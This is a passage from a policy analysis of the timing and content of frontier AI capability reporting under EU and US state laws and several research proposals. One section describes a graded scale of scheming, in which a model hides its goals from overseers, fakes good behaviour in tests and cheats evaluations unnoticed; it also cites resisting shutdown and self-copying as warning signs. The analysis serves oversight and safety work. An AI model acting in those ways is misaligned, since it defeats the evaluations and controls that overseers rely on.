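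This last gap has narrowed a little since January. The Commission can now enforce its requests for information, and it learns from an Article 52 notice that a model exists. Illinois will have its auditors from 2028. 張 reports that a new state research centre in New York will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. None of these measures would get a specific finding to a regulator on the day the developer made it.

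Kwon and Casper describe more than one option and do not recommend a single fix. One option would base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the uses that matter, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the system honestly. Another option would start duties once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model internally. That is easier to check, but it could cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

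### Toasters, drugs and reactors

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to an assumption that AI rules inherited from product law. Such rules treat development and use as separate stages and begin regulation when a product enters the market. This makes sense for toasters, because a faulty one endangers the public only once someone buys it. But a frontier model can spend months writing code and running experiments before anyone outside the company can use it.

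Regulators of some other dangerous technologies get information earlier. A drug company must give the US Food and Drug Administration its trial plans and results before and during testing, long before it can sell the drug. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site at nuclear plants and can see monitoring data in real time.

The drug and reactor comparisons both support earlier disclosure, but more strongly for some findings than for others. Drug regulators step in early because trials can harm the volunteers who take the drug. A model answering biology questions on an isolated computer puts nobody at similar risk, so the drug comparison is weak when the finding is only a test score. It is stronger when staff have connected the model to the company's own systems, which is also the case most like a running reactor.

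The nuclear comparison also has a practical problem. Inspectors at an AI company would have to follow many versions of a model through many tools, with no agreed measure of danger, while a power station is a fixed site with instruments whose readings engineers understand. Kwon and Casper accept that regulators would need secure facilities and expert staff, but point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have managed to check confidential information without leaking it.

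### A threshold crossed on 1 March

To see how the deadlines work together, suppose it is 2027, when New York's law is in force. A large developer that has signed the EU Code trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March, tests show that the model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff in California start using it for real work on 15 March, and the company releases it in the US and Europe on 1 September, with no incidents in between.

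The European Commission would be the first to hear of the model, probably before 1 March, because the developer knew how much computation it would use. Even if the developer learned only on 1 March that the model met the high-impact condition, the notice would be due by 15 March. Either way, the Commission would learn that a large model existed or was coming, but the developer would not have to tell it about the biology result.

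California could be the first to learn something about the danger itself. If the company assesses the risks of internal use on 15 March and its next summary is due on 31 March, the state finds out within a month of the discovery. If the company sent its last summary on 14 March, the next is due on 14 June, 105 days after the discovery. On a six-month schedule, the state might hear nothing until 14 September, almost two weeks after the public finds out. New York would receive its summaries at similar times but could refuse the six-month schedule. Neither state's law specifies how much a summary must reveal about the biology tests.

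Voluntary federal access under the June 2026 executive order could start on 2 August at the earliest. The public would get the transparency report on 1 September, 184 days after the discovery. The Model Report to the AI Office would be due the same day, or on 22 September with the full extension, though the interim version would already contain the company's case for accepting the risk. If Kwon and Casper's reading of the Act is right and the staff had been working in the EU, the report would have been due on 15 March.

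Suppose someone steals the model's weights on 1 June and the company notices the same day. Under the EU Code, it has until 6 June to report the theft. Under SB 53, it has to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

The table compares the main duties. Its last column shows what each would require in the original example, in which nothing goes wrong. A dash means nothing would be required.

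| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | First due in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Voluntary | Significant public release | None | Public | Report on capabilities and safety tests | 1 September or later |
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | Revoked in January 2025 | Development of a powerful model | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Red-team results and answers to questions | By about 1 June, had the rule taken effect |
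| Seoul Commitment VII (2024) | Voluntary | None | None | Public and "trusted actors" | How the company handles risks and thresholds | No date |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | High-impact condition met, or known to be coming | Two weeks | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Probably before 1 March; 15 March at the latest |
| EU Code, Model Report | In force for signatories | Placing a model on the market | By that date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Full test results, samples and case for accepting the risk | 1 September |
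| EU Code, incident reports | In force for signatories | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Facts of the incident and the response | — |
| California SB 53, transparency report | In force | Making a model available to third parties | At or before that date | Public | Summary of risk assessments and results | 1 September |
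| California SB 53, internal-use summary | In force | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summary of the assessment | Late March to mid-June; later on a longer schedule |
| California SB 53, incident reports | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Short description of the incident | — |
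| New York RAISE Act, transparency report and internal-use summary | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule for summaries | Public for the report; state AI office, in confidence, for the summary | As in California | Late March to mid-June for the summary; 1 September for the report |
| New York RAISE Act, incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State AI office; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Short description of the incident | — |
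| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Release, incident or annual audit | Before release; 72 or 24 hours for incidents | Mainly the state emergency agency | Transparency report, incident report or audit report | About 1 September, if the reporting duty has begun |

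## Why developers wait until release, and their case for it

Developers were publishing system cards at release before any law required it, and a launch gives them a deadline for finishing the work. Reporting earlier could help competitors, create legal trouble or tip off attackers, and a warning sent directly to a rival could look like collusion. Competition and antitrust matter much less when a developer reports privately to a government, but legal exposure and security remain concerns whoever the recipient is.

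### A launch gets the work done

Someone has to run the tests, interpret them and write the system card, and a launch date gives everyone involved a deadline. *Attaching requirements to model releases* points out that when a task blocks a release, there is massive pressure to finish it on time, even at the expense of quality. A worrying test result from the middle of training doesn't block a release, so it can stay in an internal document until someone needs it for the system card.

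The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that launches push developers to test their models more than to report the results. A company needs test results to decide whether a model is safe to sell, but it can sell the model without a model card. Google said on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but that the card was still "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). The eventual card was six pages long. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late that year and did not publish one for GPT-4.1.

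British lawmakers called Google's delay a "failure to honour" a commitment it made at an AI summit, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had earlier called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

The effort of writing a card explains why the public hears late, but it is a poor reason to keep a government waiting. Google says it had its results before release, so it could have sent officials a few pages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer might informally brief an agency on a new capability or preliminary findings from its own red team. Officials who can ask questions don't need a full system card. Even the public can be told something quickly, as when OpenAI produced a short notice about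 Astra overnight.

### What a report tells competitors

Competitors learn from an early report that a model exists, what it is good at and roughly when to expect it. A rival might bring forward its own launch, or move researchers to an approach that seems to have worked. If the report also explains how the developer trained the model, the rival gets the method without having to develop it.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) argued that companies should not use this worry about trade secrets as an excuse for withholding test results. Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She complained that companies share information about AI progress "on the timeline and in the format that they find most convenient". She said their trade secrets are the trained models, the techniques for building them, the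 training data and the hardware designs. Test results reveal little about any of these. An official could learn that a model helps novices make a pathogen without learning how the company built it.

Toner's argument is stronger for methods than for timing, because her list of secrets doesn't include launch dates, which a rival would still like to know. She also notes that a valuable technique may fit in one sentence, so a developer would have to check even a short report carefully.

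However, developers disclose unreleased models when it suits them, as OpenAI did when it published mathematical results from such models. The company would struggle to argue that merely admitting a model exists does it too much harm. It could more fairly object to someone else choosing the date of disclosure.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tried to work out what would make developers willing to report. They proposed giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would see how a developer had designed and trained its models, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers in the scheme would all see test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards.

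The two kinds of information are hard to separate. In the proposal's biology example, only governments would see how well a model designs experiments and explains laboratory procedures, while both governments and rivals would see how well it helps with dangerous biology. These tasks require similar skills, so a rival could probably guess a good deal about the model's general laboratory ability from the results on dangerous biology. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and don't offer a precise dividing line.

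They also expected developers to be reluctant to take part unless their competitors did, so they suggested that only developers who contributed information should receive any. Participants could also pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they reported in good faith. To protect reputations, reports to rivals and experts could leave out the developer's name, although with so few frontier developers, readers would probably often recognise a company from its tests.

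The proposal leaves open whether reports should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a threshold, and whether governments should receive them on a different schedule from everyone else. A developer could therefore accept the rest of the proposal and still wait until release to report.

A confidential report to a government avoids most of the competitive harm, provided that officials don't leak it. The main remaining disadvantage is the delay while officials study the model and rivals launch theirs.

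### Written findings and lawsuits

Suppose a developer finds in March that a model can plan cyberattacks, releases it in June, and in July someone uses it to attack a hospital. A report dated March would help the hospital's lawyers show that the developer knew of the danger. Kolt and colleagues list legal liability among developers' main worries. They add that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

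Silence protects a company less than this suggests, because a US court can order it to hand over relevant internal documents, so the March results might come out anyway. But if the company reports them, more people will know sooner, including regulators who can act on the information. In that respect, telling a government may be riskier than telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. If joining a voluntary scheme can trigger formal reporting duties, the Forum expects companies to "rationally limit what they share".

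Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a legal rule protecting a company from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. They point to existing examples in environmental and financial regulation. The protection would need to be narrow, so that a company could not report a danger, release the model anyway and escape responsibility for the harm.

Confidentiality also helps. California's summaries on internal use already have it, but it is less certain for information companies volunteer to federal agencies. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that companies need guidance on when such information might become public. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would benefit from that guidance, but the request seems reasonable because a developer can hardly judge the risk of sending a report without knowing whether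 it will stay confidential.

Publicly traded companies, such as Microsoft and Google's parent, have an additional concern because they must tell investors about material matters, meaning those important enough to affect a decision to invest. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) take up an argument that the importance of information matters more than how often companies report it, and see far-reaching implications for AI. If they are right, securities law offers little support for waiting until release, because a finding could be material months earlier. But it does give lawyers a reason to check every public statement about a model, which takes time. A private briefing to a safety agency is not a statement to investors, so this concern applies mainly to publication.

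### Reports that help attackers

Reporting a dangerous ability can create new risks. Thieves may learn from the report which company's computers are worth breaking into. If the report explains how a model attacked a piece of software, criminals could copy the method before anyone fixes the flaw. Kolt and colleagues worry that malicious actors could intercept reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them.

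Keeping quiet doesn't guarantee secrecy, though. Toner testified that an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. If hackers steal an unreleased model, outsiders who didn't know about it will have had no chance to prepare.

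Release also exposes a model to distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on the better model's answers. This requires access to the better model, so a page of test scores gives a copier much less to work with. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that looked like attempts at distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Meserole has testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut the lead to four to six months. Waiting until release to share information therefore protects the details of an attack better than it protects the model's abilities.

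Delayed publication is one answer to the risk of leaks. A developer can warn the public that a danger exists and hold back the technical details until it has safeguards and other companies have fixed their software. OpenAI did roughly this in its first notice about Astra, which gave no scores.

Telling the government instead of the public reduces the security risk because far fewer people read the report, but officials can also leak or lose information. Kolt and colleagues would choose agencies partly for their ability to keep secrets, and would let a developer tell only some of them about the most sensitive capabilities. Toner thinks direct disclosure to the government suits results from cyber, biological and nuclear tests. Those results would be the riskiest to publish, so the security argument against telling the public is often a reason to tell an agency instead.

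### Talking to rivals

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. In the US, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty about the law can deter companies from cooperating even when a court would allow it. The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

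In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. It may have been, but each company also had an obvious commercial reason to keep its unreleased models away from a competitor.

Developers do share some information. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to exchange information about flaws in models, threats to models, and "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

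The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no example of one member warning the others about an unreleased model. Its members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or any startups. Agreeing on a response seems harder than sharing information. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that, because of antitrust concerns, members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation.

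A lawsuit in September 2026 showed that the concerns had some basis. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argued that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but they did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

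Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't have to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The suit is about an alleged agreement to slow down, so it has little bearing on whether developers may share test results with each other. But it shows cautious company lawyers how quickly private plaintiffs can turn public statements about safety into a legal claim.

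The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports what a group of antitrust experts said about competing developers agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count, so they are a rough guide to expert opinion. Like the lawsuit, its question was about joint delay, and exchanging findings is probably easier to defend.

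Several of the experts wanted the agencies to comment on specific proposals, through a Justice Department "business review letter" or an FTC advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, and that guidance from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent. The agencies said in 2014 that antitrust should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law the following year.

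The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, follows the 2015 law. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about serious AI risks, including those that appear during training. A company relying on this protection in court would have to prove that safety was essentially its only purpose. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice from the public. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said in a press release from Senator Banks (2026), a sponsor of the bill, that companies with this legal cover "lose the excuse for staying silent".

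The bill's prospects are uncertain. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies may also need an exemption less than they suggest. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis (Miller), finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate implies.

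Information about an unreleased model is hard to classify under antitrust law. In comments to the antitrust agencies, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) supported legal protection for sharing AI evaluations and information about misuse, but wanted the sharing of "forward-looking" plans for innovation to remain "highly suspect". A report on a model due out in three months could contain both kinds of information. The firm invests in startups, which have reason to fear cooperation between the largest companies, but its distinction is useful. A warning that leaves out the launch date and the training method would be much easier to defend than one that includes them.

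Antitrust concerns don't explain why a developer would keep a finding from the public or a government, because a company that publishes a report or briefs officials on its own has made no agreement with a rival. Those concerns become relevant again if several companies want to jointly offer the government more time. A company that offered 90 days on its own, instead of the 30 in the June executive order, might lose ground to its competitors, and according to Just Security, antitrust fears would probably stop the companies from agreeing to offer the longer period together.

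### Why release might be the right moment

Some of the arguments for reporting at release would hold even if competition and lawsuits were not a problem. Before then, the developer is still changing the model. An early report may describe abilities that the finished version lacks, or miss ones that it gains. Google made a version of this argument in 2025, when it said that a more detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would follow the "final version", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about incident reports, where it thinks tight deadlines can produce "premature and unreliable" accounts. (How far anyone can trust early tests is a separate question.)

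Google's example also shows a weakness in the argument. The public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" while waiting for the fuller report. A developer that keeps improving its models can always say the final version is still to come.

Safeguards are a better reason to wait. Tests of raw ability show what a model can do without them, but customers get a model that refuses some requests and has filters and monitoring around it. Developers often finish these protections late. A report at release can cover both the ability and the safeguards, so readers can judge the danger they face. A report three months earlier might cause needless alarm or attract the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. This is a good reason to delay the full public report, but a weaker one for keeping the finding from officials, who may want to help test the safeguards or prepare in case they fail.

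A single report also gives customers, researchers and governments the same facts on the same day, and the developer doesn't have to keep correcting earlier versions. The Forum warns that too much sharing can bury recipients in "low-value noise", and Meserole wants channels to focus on information that people can act on. But one short warning about a crossed threshold would add little noise, and the full card could still follow at release.

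Another argument for waiting is that the public faces little risk before release, because only the company's staff and invited testers can use the model. A criminal cannot simply open an account and misuse it. If that were the only way a model could do harm, the public would lose little by waiting for the information, apart from time to prepare. The argument fails if someone steals the model or if it causes damage while staff are using it.

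Outsiders may also be able to see much of what is coming without early reports. Meserole told Congress that Mythos Preview's abilities should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. A government can use a trend like this to predict roughly how capable the next models will be, but not which company will have one first or when. Meserole acknowledged that policymakers may have been caught off guard, so he wanted stronger channels between companies and government.

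The Forum objects mainly to broad or hurried mandatory reporting, not to early sharing. Meserole says that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI, and the Forum's brief treats early confidential briefings as normal. Under a voluntary system, though, each company decides which findings to share and when, and it has the most reason to hold back those that could delay a launch or invite a penalty.

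## The case for reporting capabilities when they are first found

Pistillo and Stix want developers to decide in advance what they will report and when. Developers would agree on a series of warning signs for each dangerous capability, and a company that found one of these signs in testing would immediately tell a government institute. The reports would be confidential, and Pistillo and Stix leave aside what developers should tell the public.

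### Vague duties and late dates

The proposal responds to three faults that Pistillo and Stix found in the 2024 rules: vague content, missing dates and late deadlines. The White House commitments covered "dangerous capabilities" without specifying which ones, and Canada's code called for "sufficient information" without defining "sufficient". US government guidelines recommended sharing the results of tests run before release, but set no date for doing so.

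The researchers consider a report late even if it meets the two-week limit in Article 52 of the EU's AI Act. That seems harsh, since a developer might wait for months without the limit.

The complaints about vagueness are somewhat less justified now than they were then, but the most detailed reports are still due at release. Earlier notice would give researchers time to study a risk and build safeguards. It would also help governments judge whether a company's forecasts were reasonable.

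### Working back from a red line

If the only alarm is a single threshold, it goes off when the danger has already arrived. In 2024, scientists at a meeting in Venice called for early-warning thresholds set some way below the "red lines", which mark risks that are unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Pistillo and Stix turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Choose a dangerous capability and agree on its red line.
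2. Break the capability into precursory capabilities. These are "but for" skills, meaning that the dangerous act is impossible without them.
3. Put the skills in order, according to which depends on which.
4. Group them into zones, from far away to very close to the red line.
5. Tie each zone to a notice and to a level of secrecy.

The method borrows from nuclear engineers, who use diagrams called event trees to trace how an accident could unfold. In the researchers' example, a thief who wants to rob a vault must be able to pick the lock, which takes skill with tools, which in turn takes good hand-eye coordination. Far fewer people can pick a lock than have good coordination, so being able to pick a lock is a much stronger warning sign.

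The one detailed example of the scale concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. At the end farthest from the red line, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later it can reason that people have power over it, and then that it will do better if they don't discover its goals. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its abilities or fake good behaviour in tests, first under weak oversight and then under strong oversight. In the last zone, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

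The case for early notice is particularly strong for scheming, because a model that had reached the last zone could hide that fact. Developers can probably trust their tests more in the early zones than in the later ones.

Companies had already listed some such skills. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, named several simpler steps towards a model that could survive on its own, including gathering resources, resisting shutdown and copying itself. But each company had its own list, with no indication of which skills depended on which. Under the zoning scheme, the same finding would trigger the same notice at every company.

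### Four recommendations

The researchers' main recommendation is that developers report a precursory capability when they first identify it, before release. To show that this is normal, they point out that US nuclear plants must state their maximum power when they apply for a licence, and that laser manufacturers must give power figures in the user manual. These are weak precedents because neither rule requires a company to report a result as soon as it has one, and the laser manual comes with the product rather than before its release.

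Pistillo and Stix propose that developers send the reports to AI safety institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute). The institutes have technical staff and don't compete with developers. Most can't punish companies, so companies may speak to them more freely. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the law. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating its testers from its enforcers, or protecting companies that come forward. Under EU competition law, the first cartel member to hand over enough evidence already gets similar protection and pays no fine.

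The institutes would guard reports more closely when the capability was nearer the red line. They could classify the most sensitive reports and discuss them only with company staff who had security clearance. Information classified on national security grounds is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

This proposal is partly a reply to Shevlane and colleagues, who suggested in 2023 that developers hold back detailed results until release to avoid setting off a race between companies. If a neutral institute keeps the results secret, rivals have nothing to react to. However, secrecy also limits what anyone can do with a warning. Hospitals and software companies most need a warning when a model is close to the red line, which is when the fewest people would be allowed to read the report. Intelligence agencies handle this problem by writing "tearlines", short passages that give the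 substance of a secret report without its sources or methods. The researchers propose tearlines for sharing with other countries, but tearlines could also help warn hospitals and companies.

Finally, institutes would alert their counterparts abroad when a model reached a precursory capability, if the recipient could keep the information safe. The UK institute set a small precedent in 2024 when it shared its test results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute.

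Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, disagrees with this last step. She argues that the two institutes should not, by default, give their international network any test results before a model's release. A leak could help economic or geopolitical rivals, and companies might stop cooperating with an institute they had no legal duty to inform. She is more open to sharing with individual trusted allies. Requiring good security abroad reduces the risk of leaks, but a company may still not want foreign governments to see its results. The UK institute reportedly did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, which shows how easily an institute can lose access that depends on a company's goodwill.

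### A cybersecurity example

Suppose a developer trains a model in early 2027 and tests it often. The red line is the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. The skills, notices and dates in this table are invented.

| Zone | What the model can do | Date found | Notice to the institute | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain unfamiliar software and recognise common flaws | 11 January | One line | Confidential |
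| 2 | Find unknown flaws in ordinary software | 1 February | Test scores | Confidential, with few readers |
| 3 | Turn flaws into working attacks on practice systems | 1 March | Scores, methods and a meeting | Classified |
| 4 (red line) | Break into well-defended systems without human help | 12 April | Full results and planned safeguards | Classified at a higher level |

The company releases the model on 1 July. The date on which the institute first hears anything depends on the rule:

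| Rule | First notice | Compared with reaching the red line | Compared with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report each zone | 11 January | 91 days before | 171 days before |
| Report a single threshold, at the red line | 12 April | Same day | 80 days before |
| Report at release | 1 July | 80 days after | Same day |

The 91 days somewhat overstate the scheme's benefit, because the institute would learn very little from the first notice. The 1 March notice is the most likely to change anyone's plans, and it arrives 42 days before the red line. In that time the institute could prepare its own tests, check how well the company was protecting the model from theft, and ask the national cybersecurity agency to get ready. Under the single threshold, this work would begin on 12 April, when the dangerous model already existed.

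The advantage depends on frequent testing. If the company had tested its model only on 11 January and 12 April, it would have found zones 2, 3 and 4 on the same day. The institute would have received the one-line notice in January and then nothing until the model reached the red line.

The scheme also works best for abilities that no model has yet. Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, so the company's next flagship may be in zone 4 the first time anyone tests it. Zones would then give no more warning than a single threshold, except for developers that are still catching up.

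The warning signs for one model can appear in its predecessors, which may give more time to prepare than a single training run does. OpenAI gave its first High rating for hacking in February 2026. Anyone who took that rating seriously had about half a year to prepare before the warning about Astra, even though OpenAI did not define its High and Critical levels as a chain of skills.

### Telling the public, or telling someone before training

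Pistillo and Stix built on a simpler proposal by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe that a model has reached a "novel and major capability". The company would disclose only that the model had the capability, and could keep its methods secret. It could make the announcement through the US AI Safety Institute, which would not have to name the company.

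Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed over SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so their agreement on this point suggests the idea could appeal to people with different views on regulation. Their argument was mainly about democracy. The public can't sensibly debate how to govern AI if it doesn't know what companies are building, and a world-changing system known only to a company and a few senior officials would give those people too much power. A confidential report to an institute would not address that concern and might add to it.

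The company's own safety plan would define what counts as a major capability. That makes the proposal much easier to adopt than an agreed set of zones, but it may give less warning. If the plan in the cybersecurity example had only one threshold, at the red line, the public would first hear about the capability on 12 April. OpenAI's first notice about Astra closely resembled what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, although OpenAI named itself and had not yet confirmed the capability.

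Other proposals start before the model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things that a company could disclose before a training run, either publicly or to its government:

- when training should begin and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what is in the training data, such as biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
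- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how the company will protect the model and its staff's access to it
- who will test the model, and how long they will have.

Companies should already have this information, so Belfield expects the extra work to be small compared with the training run. Officials could also check the answers for consistency, because the length of training, the computing power and the amount of data should roughly fit the predicted capability. A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. That check is probably weaker now, because a growing share of capability gains comes after the main training run.

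Some of these details, such as training dates, are commercially sensitive. Belfield suggests that developers weigh this sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosing each item, and share some details only with governments.

Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* had earlier suggested that companies voluntarily send "training run reports" to the British government. A company would send the first version before training, ideally a month ahead, and fuller versions during training and before and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone thought one policy manager and two technical experts could run the programme. They wanted the reports even where officials could test the finished model themselves, partly because a company may run tests that the government lacks the skills to repeat.

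If training in the cybersecurity example had begun on 1 December 2026, this report would have reached the government by 1 November, 162 days before the red line, and could have contained only a forecast. An institute can use reports of this kind to decide when to have its testers ready, and would then learn through the zones what the company had found.

Two further proposals from 2025 concern work inside the company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities that emerge when AI speeds up AI research. Stix and colleagues propose that companies check whether a model has crossed any of their thresholds before staff start using it. The second rule would help a zoning scheme, because a company can't report a capability it hasn't tested for.

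### Skills out of order

The zones assume that some skills depend on others, and these dependencies are easy to get wrong. In the cybersecurity example, zone 3 doesn't really depend on zone 2, because a model could write an attack for a flaw that a human had found. A model needs both skills to reach the red line alone, but it could gain them in either order. Pistillo and Stix allow for this by recommending that later versions link the skills in a network. A company would then report whichever skill appeared first, so assuming the wrong order would do little damage.

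It would be worse if a model could reach the red line without one of the supposedly essential skills, because institutes might relax when they saw that the model lacked that skill.

A model may also get help from a person who has the skills it lacks. A criminal who is good at finding flaws, for example, may need a model only to write the attack. "But for" skills describe what a model needs to do the whole job alone, so a scheme built on them could put a model in zone 3 even though a criminal could already use it to do harm. Developers could deal with this by setting a separate, lower red line for misuse, but they would then have more zones to agree on.

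In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Pistillo accepts that a list of precursory capabilities could be inaccurate or incomplete, and that models might improve too fast for it, but he replies that experts can begin with the parts they are most sure of and update the list as they learn more. He also thinks that working out these precursors would help people understand how a catastrophe might happen. These are fair reasons to try, but they would not justify treating an early list as complete.

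### Too many alarms

If an ability really is essential, a model that lacks it can't do the dangerous thing alone, which is reassuring. Having the ability is much weaker evidence that a model will become dangerous. Suppose 20 models reach zone 2 and only one ever reaches zone 4. Then 19 of the 20 notices about zone 2 will have been false alarms, even if every test was accurate. Errors in the tests would add more.

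Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Pistillo and Stix respond to worries about secrecy, liability and racing, but not to this one. Their zones suggest an answer, though, since an institute could just file a notice about zone 1 or 2 and save its staff's time for zone 3.

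It would also help if everyone knew beforehand how to respond to a notice, since an official could otherwise receive an excellent early warning and not know what to do with it. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each record what they would do in a given scenario and what would prompt them to do it. A notice about zone 3 might then automatically bring in more testers or tighten security.

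Like Kolt and colleagues, Mulani and Whittlestone worried that reporting could discourage testing. They suggested giving companies assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

### Getting developers to agree

A shared set of zones requires competing companies to agree on what is dangerous, which skills lead to it and how to test for them. Pistillo would eventually like an official standard, but he notes that the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce one. So he suggests that companies first use the Frontier Model Forum to reach a rough agreement, and standards bodies could then refine it.

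Three years is far too long to spend writing a standard for hacking capabilities. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that none of the models it had tested had crossed even its early-warning line for cyberattacks. Thirteen months later, when a standard begun that July would still have been unfinished, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. The two organisations used different tests and thresholds, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how quickly these capabilities advanced.

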